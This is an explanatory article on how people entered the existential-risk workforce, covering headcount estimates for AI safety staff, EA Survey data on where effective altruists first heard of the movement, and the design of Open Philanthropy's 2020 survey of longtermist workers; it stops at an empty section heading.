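# How people entered the existential-risk workforce: evidence on effective altruism, the rationality community and other routes

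## The existential-risk workforce, effective altruism and the rationality community

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future, such as an engineered plague or an artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control. The existential-risk workforce consists of people whose job is to reduce these risks. Most of them work on AI. Technical AI safety researchers study how to build systems that do what their designers intend, and how to notice when they don't. People in AI policy, which many of them call governance, work on the rules that companies and governments follow. Others work in biosecurity, mainly against deliberately made pandemics. Community builders find and train people for the field by running university groups, fellowships and conferences.

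Many people who work on existential risk came to it through effective altruism, a movement about doing as much good as possible, or through the rationality community, a loose group who study clear thinking. Others came from computer science departments or government posts and had little to do with either. People in the field disagree about the proportions, partly because they disagree about whom to count.

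### How many people there are

The best recent count of the AI part of the workforce is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). He listed 70 technical AI safety organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated their current staff at 604 full-time equivalents. He also found 49 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with a staff of 500, bringing the total to about 1,100. His count for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical work.

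McAleese estimated the staff numbers for each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their authors, and he calls each number "an intuitive guess". At the big AI companies, where most employees do other work, he tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He accepts that this misses employees who spend only some of their time on safety. He estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the true figure was above 40. Another reader noticed that the list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. The total is therefore accurate to the nearest few hundred at best.

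McAleese's 2025 estimate is probably too low. One commenter noted that he had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50 in his earlier post and above 100 in the new one. The commenter reasoned that if he keeps finding people he had missed, he is probably missing people now, and that past revisions suggest an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff rather than 600. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but he had also changed his model. The old model had each organisation start with one person and grow steadily. The new one gives each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early years but does not affect the 2025 figure, so the growth rate he fitted, 21 per cent a year for technical staff, is likely too low.

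McAleese is most likely to have missed academics. In a comment under the forum post *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he wrote that he suspected academic AI safety had grown faster than the new effective altruist organisations, so that the true number "could be much higher". A professor who moved into AI safety from mainstream machine learning is harder to find on a list of AI safety organisations, and presumably also less likely to have come through effective altruism. A list that leaves such people out will therefore make the movement's share of the workforce look larger than it is.

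An older estimate shows how much the total depends on the definition of the workforce. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at about 400, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. He averaged three estimates. For technical work alone, the AI Watch database gave him 196 people and an earlier list of McAleese's gave 267. The third estimate, adapted from one by Gavin Leech, also counts a share of academic computer science and gave 580. The three intervals overlap a good deal, but the academics presumably account for much of the difference. Hilton also thought that another 800 or so people worked in complementary roles, as support staff at the same organisations, but this figure was very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. Still, counting support staff, such as operations managers at safety institutes, could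 double or triple the size of the workforce, and they may not have entered it by the same routes as the people who work directly on the risk.

The closest thing to a 2026 update covers four companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted under another title, reports a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic. The three companies that answered called the estimates too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic added that safety work is spread across all its key teams. But the count also included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a bounty, and staff who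 try to keep chatbots from worsening a user's mental illness. Much of that work is unrelated to extinction, so adding the 373 to McAleese's total would be a mistake.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a looser figure of "only a few thousand" people focused on the most important challenges from AI. A fair estimate from these counts is that between one thousand and a few thousand people work on the catastrophic risks of AI. None of the counts covers biosecurity.

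### The two communities

Effective altruism (EA) starts from the question of how a person can do the most good with a given amount of money or a working life. The founding text for many members is "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 article in which the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the distant poor than is customary. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. Late that year the people behind both projects set up an umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which gave the movement its name. CEA runs the EA Global conferences and supports local and university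 groups. Much of early EA concerned global poverty, and a good deal of it still does.

The rationality community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, on how people reason badly and how they might do better. He published most of them on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he opened the forum LessWrong, which became the community's main meeting place. The community worried about AI from the start. Yudkowsky had helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and he wrote the Sequences partly to find people who could work on AI risk. In 2012 members of the same circle founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops.

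Two more organisations link these communities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" introduced much of the subject's vocabulary, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about machines far more capable than people. The funder Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

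In 2020 Open Philanthropy also surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work of this kind, about how they had got there. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, explains that it was meant to improve decisions about grants for community building. The best evidence on how people entered the field therefore comes from an organisation that paid for many of the routes into it. Its role as a funder explains whom it asked and what it wanted to know, but is no reason to distrust the answers.

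### Why the two overlap

The effective altruism and rationality communities have shared people, money and venues for most of their history, although one is concerned with charity and the other with reasoning. Yudkowsky's essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, which Bostrom's institute, FHI, backed when the blog started in 2006. CEA developed a few years later in the same city as FHI, and the two came to share an office building. In 2015 Bostrom and MIRI's director, Nate Soares, sat on a panel about AI with Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at EA Global, an effective altruism conference held at Google's headquarters in California. In 2016 and 2017 Open Philanthropy made grants to FHI, to the rationality organizations MIRI and CFAR, and to the effective altruist organizations CEA and 80,000 Hours.

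Individual careers also span these groups. AI Watch, the database that Hilton used, lists ten organisations for the researcher Paul Christiano, including FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, and seven for Bostrom. These affiliations were not necessarily all jobs. But someone who came across Christiano's ideas in, say, 2016 could have done so through an effective altruist funder, an Oxford institute or a rationalist research group.

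MacAskill wrote that AI safety overlaps far more with effective altruism and the rationality community than other causes do "because it’s more homegrown". Campaigns for global health and against factory farming existed before effective altruism and continued outside it, whereas AI safety had no such earlier movement. The remark appeared in the discussion under Barnes (2023), *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum post that asked whether the two should now grow apart. MacAskill thought AI safety had become big enough to need its own movement.

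There were signs that this was already happening. In the same discussion, David Manheim, who works on risk policy, said that "high hundreds" had been a reasonable estimate of the field's size six months earlier, but that governments had since taken an interest, and the British government's AI taskforce and related groups alone must have hired about a hundred people. This was a guess in a comment thread, as were most of the claims there, and Barnes labelled his own post as rough speculation. Still, the growth he described is consistent with McAleese's estimates, in which non-technical staff rose from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025. Better counting explains some of that increase, but probably not most of it.

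### Four questions that people confuse

When someone claims that most AI safety researchers "came from EA", the claim could be an answer to any of four questions:

1. Where did the person first meet the ideas? This is first contact, and it might be a book, a friend or a blog post that had no further effect. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is the main source for people in the field, and a much larger survey of effective altruists in general, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs, provides a comparison.
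2. What helped them most on the way to their present work? The answer is a credited influence, because it rests on the person's own judgement. Open Philanthropy asked about this in 2020 and again in 2023.
3. Which programme or employer took them in? Here the evidence comes mostly from training programmes and careers services, which know how their applicants found them.
4. What do they call themselves today? Only surveys of working researchers can answer this, and there the dispute over whom to count comes back in full.

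The same person can be classified differently depending on what a survey asks. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* at nineteen and think little more about it. Three years later, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours persuades her to apply for a research fellowship, which leads to a job at Google DeepMind. She has never been to an effective altruist meeting and would not call herself a member. She came through effective altruism if the measure is what she credits as an influence, but has no connection with it if the measure is what she calls herself. Her first contact was a book by an Oxford philosopher whom both effective altruists and rationalists read, so a survey of first contact would have to decide how to classify it. The 2020 survey avoided this difficulty by grouping effective altruism, much rationalist thought and work on global catastrophes as "EA/EA-adjacent ideas",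 but its answers about that group do not distinguish between the movements.

Some people also enter AI safety before they encounter effective altruism. David Nash, who also replied to Barnes, described meeting someone at EA Global in London in 2023 who had done an AI safety fellowship first and only learned that the conference covered AI safety when somebody later suggested going. Manheim made a similar point about belief. In his experience, many of the AI safety people whom others call effective altruists do not accept cause neutrality, the principle that one should choose a problem purely by how much good one can do there. They are worried about AI and want to prevent a disaster. Some of them might not consider themselves effective altruists.

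The age of the 2020 survey is a further problem. Rose thinks, without clean data, that most of the influences its respondents reported took effect between 2015 and 2018. Open Philanthropy had aimed at fairly recent entrants, but the newest were not yet known to the advisers who suggested names. McAleese counted 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Some of the additional 700 or so were surely there in 2022 and he had missed them, but a large part of today's workforce probably arrived after the 2020 survey closed, when AI was in the news every day and people no longer needed LessWrong or a university EA group to hear that it might be dangerous.

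## How people first heard of effective altruism, and how many came from LessWrong

In the early 2010s, people often first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong. If one of them later took a job in AI safety, a survey might count them as having come through effective altruism, even though they were already reading LessWrong when they heard of it. The best evidence on how common this was is the EA Survey, which volunteers started in 2014 and Rethink Priorities now runs. Every edition has included a question about where respondents first heard of effective altruism.

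The EA Survey covers people with an interest in effective altruism, many of whom have no connection to existential risk. In 2014, when respondents could choose as many causes as they liked, 579 of 813 supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had engaged with the community "however loosely". Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is a better guide to people who work on existential risk, but the EA Survey has about ten times as many respondents and goes back further.

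### The answers from 2014 to 2024

Two small effective altruist groups, Charity Science and .impact, released the first edition of the survey in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reports that 2,408 people opened the page. Of these, 1,146 answered whether they could be described as effective altruists, and the 813 who said yes make up the sample. People most often first heard of the movement through LessWrong (255), followed by friends (119) and Giving What We Can (82). Only 41 named 80,000 Hours.

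LessWrong's share in 2014 was either 31 or 39 per cent, depending on the denominator. The 255 people who named LessWrong were 31 per cent of the whole sample and 39 per cent of the 653 who picked a named source. The remaining respondents skipped the question (68) or chose "Other" (92). The survey team later started its chart of the whole series at 39.1 per cent, which makes the decline look steeper than it would from 31 per cent.

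The table shows how the main answers changed. Slate Star Codex, called Astral Codex Ten since 2021, is the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who used to write for LessWrong and shares many of its readers. The last column shows the share of the newest members, not of all respondents, who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours.

| Edition | Sample | Friend or other personal contact | 80,000 Hours | LessWrong | Slate Star Codex | 80,000 Hours, newest members only |
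|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 14.6% | 5.0% | 31.4% | – | – |
| 2018 | – | 16% | 8% | 12% | 5% | – |
| 2019 | 2,137 | 14% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 17% |
| 2020 | 1,912 | 16.3% | 12.8% | about 8% | about 5% | 16.5% |
| 2022 | over 3,500 | 22.6% | 13.5% | – | 4.4% | – |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 6–7% | 8.4% | 24.6% |

The 2018 figures come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which doesn't give the 2018 sample size. For 2020, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports a fall since 2019 of between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points for LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, which the table subtracts from the 2019 figures. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* lists LessWrong among the sources that had become less common but shows its share only on a chart. The 2022 sample size counts everyone who took part. The 2024 sample size is the one for the results on causes in Ballan's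 *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and slightly more or fewer people may have answered the question about first contact.

The overall 2024 figure for LessWrong, 6 or 7 per cent, is inferred from separate figures for men and women. In that edition, 7.7 per cent of men and 3.6 per cent of women had first heard of effective altruism there. Women were about a quarter of the sample, judging by how the men's and women's figures for other sources average out.

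The drop from 12 to 9.6 per cent between 2018 and 2019 may not be real, because Rethink Priorities changed the list of answers between the two editions and warns against comparing them directly. But the fall from about a third in 2014 to under a tenth is too large for that change to explain.

Respondents could choose only one source, although the sources overlapped. In 2019, 58 people who had chosen LessWrong gave more detail. About a quarter of them mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long novel that Yudkowsky published online to teach his ideas about reasoning. Another 14 per cent mentioned an in-person event, and a further 14 per cent mentioned a local group. Some people who had met the movement through the rationality community chose other answers. A fifth of the 35 people who explained their choice of Slate Star Codex also mentioned LessWrong, as did 18 per cent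 of the 75 who had ticked "I don't remember" but then recalled something.

For this reason it makes sense to add LessWrong and Slate Star Codex together when estimating how many people came from the rationality community. The sum was 17 per cent in 2018, 16 per cent in 2019, about 13 per cent in 2020 and about 15 per cent in 2024. LessWrong's share kept falling over these years, but the combined share changed little. Most of the rationality community's decline as a source of effective altruists had therefore happened by 2018, and growth in Slate Star Codex's share offset some of LessWrong's later decline. The 2024 sum is probably too high, though, because many people took the survey that year after following a link from Alexander's blog.

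### All respondents and new members

Apart from the last column, the percentages in the table describe everyone who answered, including people who had joined many years earlier, so they change slowly when recruitment changes. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 300 of whom came from LessWrong, and then people stop joining through LessWrong. If 200 people join from elsewhere in the next year, LessWrong's share of all members falls only from 30 to 25 per cent, while its share of that year's new members falls to zero.

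In 2019, 80,000 Hours and LessWrong had each introduced 9.6 per cent of all respondents to effective altruism, but 80,000 Hours had introduced 17 per cent of those who joined in 2018 and 2019, more than any other source. Podcasts were also a more common source among recent joiners a year later, accounting for 15.2 per cent of the people who got involved in 2020. Of the podcast group who gave details, 59 per cent credited Sam Harris, a popular American podcaster who had interviewed MacAskill.

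Rethink Priorities found that LessWrong had clearly declined as a source of newer members by 2019, and Sleegers and Moss found the same in 2022. The 2024 edition again had fewer people from LessWrong among recent members than among older ones. So the fall in its overall share reflects a change in who was joining. None of these reports gives LessWrong's share of a single year's new members, so it is hard to say how little it has contributed to recent recruitment.

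A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that LessWrong was sending fewer people. One reader of the 2022 results asked whether the older sources had become worse at recruiting or whether there were now more sources, each with a smaller share. A member of the survey team checked the raw numbers for two of the older sources and found that GiveWell had supplied similar numbers of respondents across the years, while Giving What We Can had supplied fewer than at its peak. Nobody reported the raw numbers for LessWrong. Another reader pointed out that Giving What We Can had turned its local chapters into effective altruism groups around 2017, which moved some of its recruits into a different category.

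The number of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong can, however, be estimated from the percentages. It was 255 in 2014, about 205 in 2019, about 150 in 2020 and about 120 in 2024. Each edition includes people who joined in any earlier year, so the number would not fall just because LessWrong stopped recruiting. It can fall only if people leave the movement or the survey stops reaching them, and presumably both happened. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this is also a problem for comparisons between older and newer members within one edition. The people who joined in 2013 and still answer surveys in 2024 are the ones who stayed, and people from some sources may have been more likely to stay than others. The best comparison would be between people who had joined in the year before each edition, since few of them would have had time to leave.

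Deliberate recruitment partly replaced LessWrong. The survey team classified 1,196 accounts from respondents to the 2024 survey by whether effective altruists had been trying to reach them. Effective altruists had tried to reach 31 per cent, for instance through advertisements, groups or talks. Another 24 per cent had come across something effective altruists had made, often by searching for advice on an ethical career and finding 80,000 Hours. The other 45 per cent had heard from a friend, read about the movement in the press or come to it in some other way that involved no outreach.

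LessWrong has declined much less as an influence on people getting involved than as the place they first heard of effective altruism. The survey also includes a question about what was important for getting involved, and respondents can choose several answers. The share choosing LessWrong fell from 44 per cent in 2014 to around 20 per cent in 2017 and has stayed near there. In 2024, roughly three times as many respondents said LessWrong was important for getting involved as said they had first heard of effective altruism there. First-contact figures alone therefore understate the rationality community's part in drawing people into the movement.

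### How the survey reached people

Nobody has a list of effective altruists, so survey organisers can't draw a random sample. They post links to the survey where they expect to find members, and where they post affects the answers. A link on LessWrong brings in people who read LessWrong, many of whom first heard of effective altruism there.

This was a serious problem in 2014. Hurford and his colleagues posted the survey on LessWrong and in most of the movement's Facebook groups. Slate Star Codex shared it, and it went to mailing lists for MIRI and for people who had attended CFAR's workshops. But it did not appear on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or GiveWell. Link tracking showed that 288 respondents arrived through LessWrong, 165 through the main effective altruism Facebook group or the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and 121 through personal messages from the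 organisers. Another 12 came through smaller channels, and the remaining 228 or so could not be traced. So 35 per cent of all respondents, and about half of those whose route was known, came through LessWrong.

Hurford and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated LessWrong's share, but gave two reasons to think the effect was limited. First, only 45 per cent of those who had used the LessWrong link said they had found the survey on LessWrong, which suggests that many of them also belonged to other parts of the movement. Second, when 80,000 Hours surveyed its own members at about the same time, LessWrong ranked behind only CEA among the places where they had learned of effective altruism.

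The comparison with 80,000 Hours is the better evidence, because its survey reached people through a different organisation and LessWrong still came near the top. LessWrong was probably among the two or three largest sources of effective altruists in 2014. But the 31 per cent figure is likely too high, and Hurford and his colleagues did not publish a version that excluded people who came through the LessWrong link.

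Rethink Priorities has since run that kind of check on other sources. In 2020, 25 per cent of respondents had followed a link to the survey from 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours from 12.8 to about 8 per cent. Rethink Priorities calls this an extreme over-correction. People whom 80,000 Hours introduced to effective altruism are more likely to hear about the survey from it, so removing everyone who used its link removes many genuine recruits. The true figure should lie between the two percentages.

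In 2024 the largest group, 29.4 per cent, took the survey after the organisers emailed them directly. Another 18.5 per cent came through 80,000 Hours and 14.6 per cent through Alexander's blog. Excluding respondents who came through 80,000 Hours lowers that organisation's share of first contacts from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. Excluding those who came through the blog lowers the blog's share from 8.4 to 4.6 per cent, close to its 4.4 per cent in 2022. The apparent doubling of the blog's share in two years may therefore be mostly due to where people found the survey. Using 4.6 per cent for the blog also lowers the combined share for LessWrong and Slate Star Codex in 2024 from about 15 to about 11 per cent.

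The survey may have gone from overcounting people from LessWrong to undercounting them. In 2014 a large part of the sample came through a link on LessWrong. By 2022, according to one reader of the results, the survey was advertised mostly in spaces run by CEA or funded by Open Philanthropy. He said he was very uncertain, but he suspected that LessWrong users had a poor opinion of those spaces and spent less time there. If he was right, some of the decline in LessWrong's figure comes from the sampling, though probably not most of it. 80,000 Hours has done much better among recent members than it used to, and its growth remains when the respondents it referred to the survey are excluded.

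### Engagement and concern about AI

LessWrong might matter more than its share suggests if its recruits were more committed than others or more likely to work on AI risk. The survey team has looked at commitment in each edition since 2018 and found little evidence that LessWrong recruits were more committed. Respondents rate their engagement from one, for people who have heard of effective altruism but don't engage with it, to five, for those who are heavily involved and might work at an effective altruist organisation. The team counts the top two levels as highly engaged.

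In 2019, people who first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact or a local group were more likely to be highly engaged. Those who first heard of it from Slate Star Codex or Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, were less likely to be. In later editions of the survey, people who first heard through TED talks were also more likely to be highly engaged, while those who first heard through podcasts or 80,000 Hours were less likely to be in some years. LessWrong did not stand out in either direction. These comparisons are confounded by time, because newer members tend to be less engaged and some sources have recruited mostly in recent years. When Rethink Priorities controlled for other factors in a regression on the 2019 data, where someone first heard of effective altruism did not predict engagement.

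In 2024, Slate Star Codex had introduced 11.9 per cent of the less engaged respondents to effective altruism and 5.4 per cent of the highly engaged. The existential-risk workforce seems likely to draw mainly on highly engaged members. If it does, the blog's 8.4 per cent share of all respondents probably overstates how many people it brought into that work.

The evidence on AI risk is weak and dates from 2014. Hurford and colleagues grouped respondents by the link they had used to reach the survey and compared the causes they supported. Among those who came through LessWrong, 45.5 per cent supported work on existential risk, against 40 per cent of those from Facebook and 33.9 per cent of those whom the organisers had contacted personally. This is the expected order, but the report contradicts itself on whether the differences are statistically significant. The table marks them as highly significant,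 while the discussion says there was no significant difference in the causes people chose.

If the three groups were really the same, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (chi-square test, p ≈ 0.09, assuming everyone in the groups answered). The significant result in the table may come from the people whose route was unknown, since the table's test included them. The groups are based on how people found the survey, so someone who clicked on a LessWrong link might have first heard of effective altruism from a friend.

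The later reports on how people got involved compare the sources by engagement, gender and race, but not by cause. Moss and Schmiess analysed the 2020 respondents' views on causes and found that support for longtermist causes, which include reducing existential risk, rises with engagement. Since people from LessWrong were no more engaged than others, engagement would not explain any extra concern they have about AI. The obvious explanation is that many of them had read about AI on LessWrong before they heard of effective altruism.

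People who came from elsewhere often changed which cause they prioritised after joining. According to the survey team's earlier analyses, about 60 per cent of longtermists in the movement had previously prioritised a different cause. Many people now working on AI safety may therefore have joined effective altruism to help the global poor and met the arguments about AI there, rather than arriving already persuaded by the rationality community.

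### LessWrong readers who identify with effective altruism

The LessWrong community has surveyed itself since 2009, when 166 people took part. Alexander ran the early surveys. Responses reached 3,083 in 2016 and fell to 61 in 2020, then rose to 558 in 2023 after a volunteer revived the survey. Like the EA Survey, these surveys include only people who see the link and choose to answer. In 2023, three quarters of respondents found the survey on LessWrong itself, and another 17 per cent found it on the chat service Discord.

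In 2013, 35 per cent of those who answered the question identified as effective altruists. The 2023 census included a similar question with a middle answer. Of 542 people, 28 per cent considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, 35 per cent said "sorta" and 37 per cent said no. It is hard to say whether identification has risen or fallen, because some of those who said "sorta" would presumably have said yes if they had had to choose. Nearly two thirds felt some connection with effective altruism. A reader who said no and went into AI safety would have come through the rationality community alone.

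The census also recorded how many people went the other way, from effective altruism to LessWrong. In 2023 only 21 people, or 4 per cent, had found LessWrong through an effective altruism site, compared with 28.5 per cent through the Harry Potter novel and 16.3 per cent through Slate Star Codex. Twenty of the 21 had been in the community for five years or less, and they made up 6.6 per cent of that group, so this route is recent, though still small.

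The same organiser published results from the 2024 census in March 2025, and LessWrong's *Surveys* also lists a census from December 2025. The 2025 census is unlikely to extend the comparison, because he removed the questions about membership of neighbouring communities from the draft, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*.

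## Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey: who was asked and how they first met the ideas

Open Philanthropy's survey, unlike the EA Survey, was by invitation. Between September and November 2020, the funder sent a long questionnaire to 242 people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to do a lot of good for the long-term future. The results therefore describe only the part of the workforce made up of people known to the funder's network.

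### How people got onto the list

Eli Rose designed the survey with Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community. They first asked advisers in each field to recommend people, choosing advisers who knew many people in the field and whose judgement they trusted. The fields Open Philanthropy lists include technical AI safety, applied AI work, biosecurity, emerging technologies, s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), and community building for both effective altruism and rationality. Zabel then reviewed the names, using her own judgement and the opinions of a few other advisers and staff.

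The person they had in mind met four criteria:

1. The person did longtermist priority work or was interested in doing it. This was a loose term for whatever the funder's longtermist staff thought most important, in practice mainly AI risk, biosecurity and community building.
2. Staff or advisers thought the person's career had a high expected value, meaning that it would probably do a lot of good on average.
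3. They had formed that opinion, or raised it considerably, since mid-2017.
4. The person knew enough about effective altruism and its neighbours, or was close enough to someone in those circles, that detailed questions about them would not seem odd.

A small number of respondents did not meet all four criteria. The second was also hard to apply consistently. Advisers were told to name people they would spend at least a few hours a year helping. They also had to be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being shut out of the field. Rose expects advisers interpreted this quite differently.

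The fourth criterion matters most for estimating how many people came through neither community. A machine learning professor who had started working on AI safety without ever meeting an effective altruist would probably not have been invited, however good their work was. The list of invitations would have looked much the same whether half the field or none of it was like that professor, so the survey can't be used to estimate the share of outsiders.

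The choice of advisers could also have affected the results, because some of them worked at organisations that appeared in the questionnaire. An adviser who ran workshops, for instance, would know the people who had attended, and would presumably be more likely to recommend them than equally good people who had not.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 (just under 90 per cent) filled in the questionnaire. Each received $200 to keep or have sent to a charity. Rose had told them to expect two hours of work, but he thinks the typical time was closer to three, compared with about 20 minutes for the EA Survey. He suspects that people closer to effective altruism were more willing to answer, and the 25 who didn't answer seemed to him somewhat more often to be on the edges of the funder's social network.

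Only 25 people were missing, so their absence can't have made much difference. For example, 36 per cent of respondents had first met the ideas with the help of someone they knew. If all 25 missing people had too, the figure would have been 43 per cent, and if none had, it would have been 33 per cent. The people who were never invited are a much bigger source of uncertainty.

### Who answered

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for, based on their stated career plans and what staff already knew about them. Three categories concerned AI: technical research, policy, and a mixed group that included forecasters and people with other jobs at AI companies. Other categories covered broader policy work, theoretical research on global priorities, big-picture research (done mostly at FHI or Open Philanthropy), and "meta" work, which meant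 community building and raising money for the field.

About 15 per cent of respondents had a clear interest or experience in more than one area, and Rose often found it debatable which area to put them in. Many others went into an "unsure/unclear" category, partly because respondents were fairly young on average. Some of them might never have ended up in longtermist work. The 217 therefore included both people already in the workforce and people the funder hoped would join it.

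They were unusually well educated. Thirty-nine per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61 per cent had studied at one of the top 15 universities, based on an average of two world rankings. Counting only undergraduate degrees, the figure was 44 per cent, against about 15 per cent in the 2019 EA Survey. But the proportion who had taken a science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject was similar, at 68 per cent of Rose's respondents and between 60 and 70 per cent of the EA Survey's.

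About 7 per cent of Open Philanthropy's respondents had been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 8 per cent each at Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT had fewer than half as many undergraduates as either. In the EA Survey, Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead of MIT. Rose thinks that the funder's selectivity, its acquaintances or its focus on the long-term future must somehow explain the difference, but he doesn't know how.

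Respondents also rated their engagement with effective altruism on the EA Survey's five-point scale, with the same wording, and reported much higher engagement than the EA Survey's respondents did. Rose points out that this is expected given the fourth criterion. The result therefore doesn't show that people who work on existential risk are mostly committed effective altruists.

Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career. Two people with a weight of 50 count as much as one with a weight of 100. An adviser who had read summaries of everyone's background and plans proposed weights for all 217 respondents. Other advisers proposed different weights where they disagreed, and the staff averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, and a few were far higher.

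Weighting can change a result a lot. If nine of ten respondents each have a weight of 10 and the tenth has a weight of 110, a book that only the tenth mentions has influenced 10 per cent of respondents but gets 55 per cent of the weight.

The funder has kept the individual weights private, and Rose stresses how uncertain they are. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do impressive things. Six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or were closely associated with it all got the same weight, so that the funder would not have to rank its own colleagues. When Rose dropped everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30 per cent of the sample, the main results barely changed. The weights matter mostly for the results on which influences helped people. For first contact, Rose counted people, so the percentages below weight everyone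 equally.

### How Rose classified the first contacts

Respondents answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list of sources. They first wrote a paragraph or two on how they had come to pursue this kind of work, which Rose called their "origin story", and then described how they had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". According to Open Philanthropy, Rose read every answer himself and tagged it with a source, such as 80,000 Hours or a school class. He marked answers "unclear" when they gave too little detail.

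About 15 per cent of respondents got two or three tags, so the percentages for the tags add up to more than 100. Some of these respondents could not remember, or did not say, which of several sources had come first. Others had found two sources independently at about the same time, such as a person who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and separately came across the 80,000 Hours website. In these cases Rose added a second tag only if he was fairly sure that one source had not led to the other.

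The hardest judgement was when to credit a friend. Rose used the tag "personal contact" for a one-to-one relationship, such as a friend, partner or relative, and only if that person was central to the story. In a case where a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel, and the respondent loved it and started spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose tagged the novel. If the friend had kept discussing the ideas with the respondent over several months, Rose would presumably have tagged the friend. He admits that the distinction "may be ill-advised and inconsistent".

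To check how much this coding rule mattered, Rose also recorded whether a personal contact had played any part. One had for 79 of the 217 respondents (36 per cent), about 10 percentage points more than received the "personal contact" tag. So roughly 20 people followed a recommendation from a friend or relative but appear in the results under a book, a website or something else. The rule therefore makes written sources, including rationalist ones, look more important than they would if these people were counted under personal contact. The 36 per cent figure slightly understates human contact, because Rose did not count meeting the ideas at a workshop.

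Rose also had to decide how to count Peter Singer, whose books and articles are much older than effective altruism. Several respondents had read *Animal Liberation* or "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and later discovered the movement independently. Rose did not count this as first contact. He used the Singer tag only for people who came in through something that mentioned effective altruism, such as Singer's TED talk. Someone who had read Singer at school and found LessWrong at university would therefore count as a recruit from LessWrong, even if Singer was the reason they cared about doing good.

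### Where respondents first met the ideas

Personal contact was the most common tag, at about 26 per cent. Respondents did not name anyone more than twice, so no individual was behind many of these introductions. This is a little surprising in such a small field, and suggests that the ideas spread more through many ordinary friendships than through a few recruiters.

Most of the other first contacts were through things people had read or heard. Many respondents who started with the 80,000 Hours website did not say how they had found it, but four found it through Google searches related to careers that make a difference, and two through a friend's recommendation. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* introduced about twice as many people as his podcast interviews did. Wait But Why, a popular blog of long illustrated essays, introduced half as many people as Giving What We Can, and Open Philanthropy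 was surprised that the blog introduced so many.

About nine people (4 per cent) first met the ideas in a school or university class, more than through either Slate Star Codex or Bostrom's work. All but one of the classes were at university, and all but one were in philosophy. Two people had taken Singer's class at Princeton. Among those who met the ideas through a local or university group, the largest number had gone to an event, while others had seen the group at a fair for new students or on a list of student societies.

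Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey mostly covers success stories and includes hardly anyone who became interested and then lost interest. If 80,000 Hours introduced ten times as many people to the ideas as university philosophy classes did, but only a few of them went on to work in the field, the two could still have similar shares of the survey's results. The survey can help explain where the funder's contacts came from, but not which source is best at turning newcomers into researchers.

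### Comparison with the EA Survey

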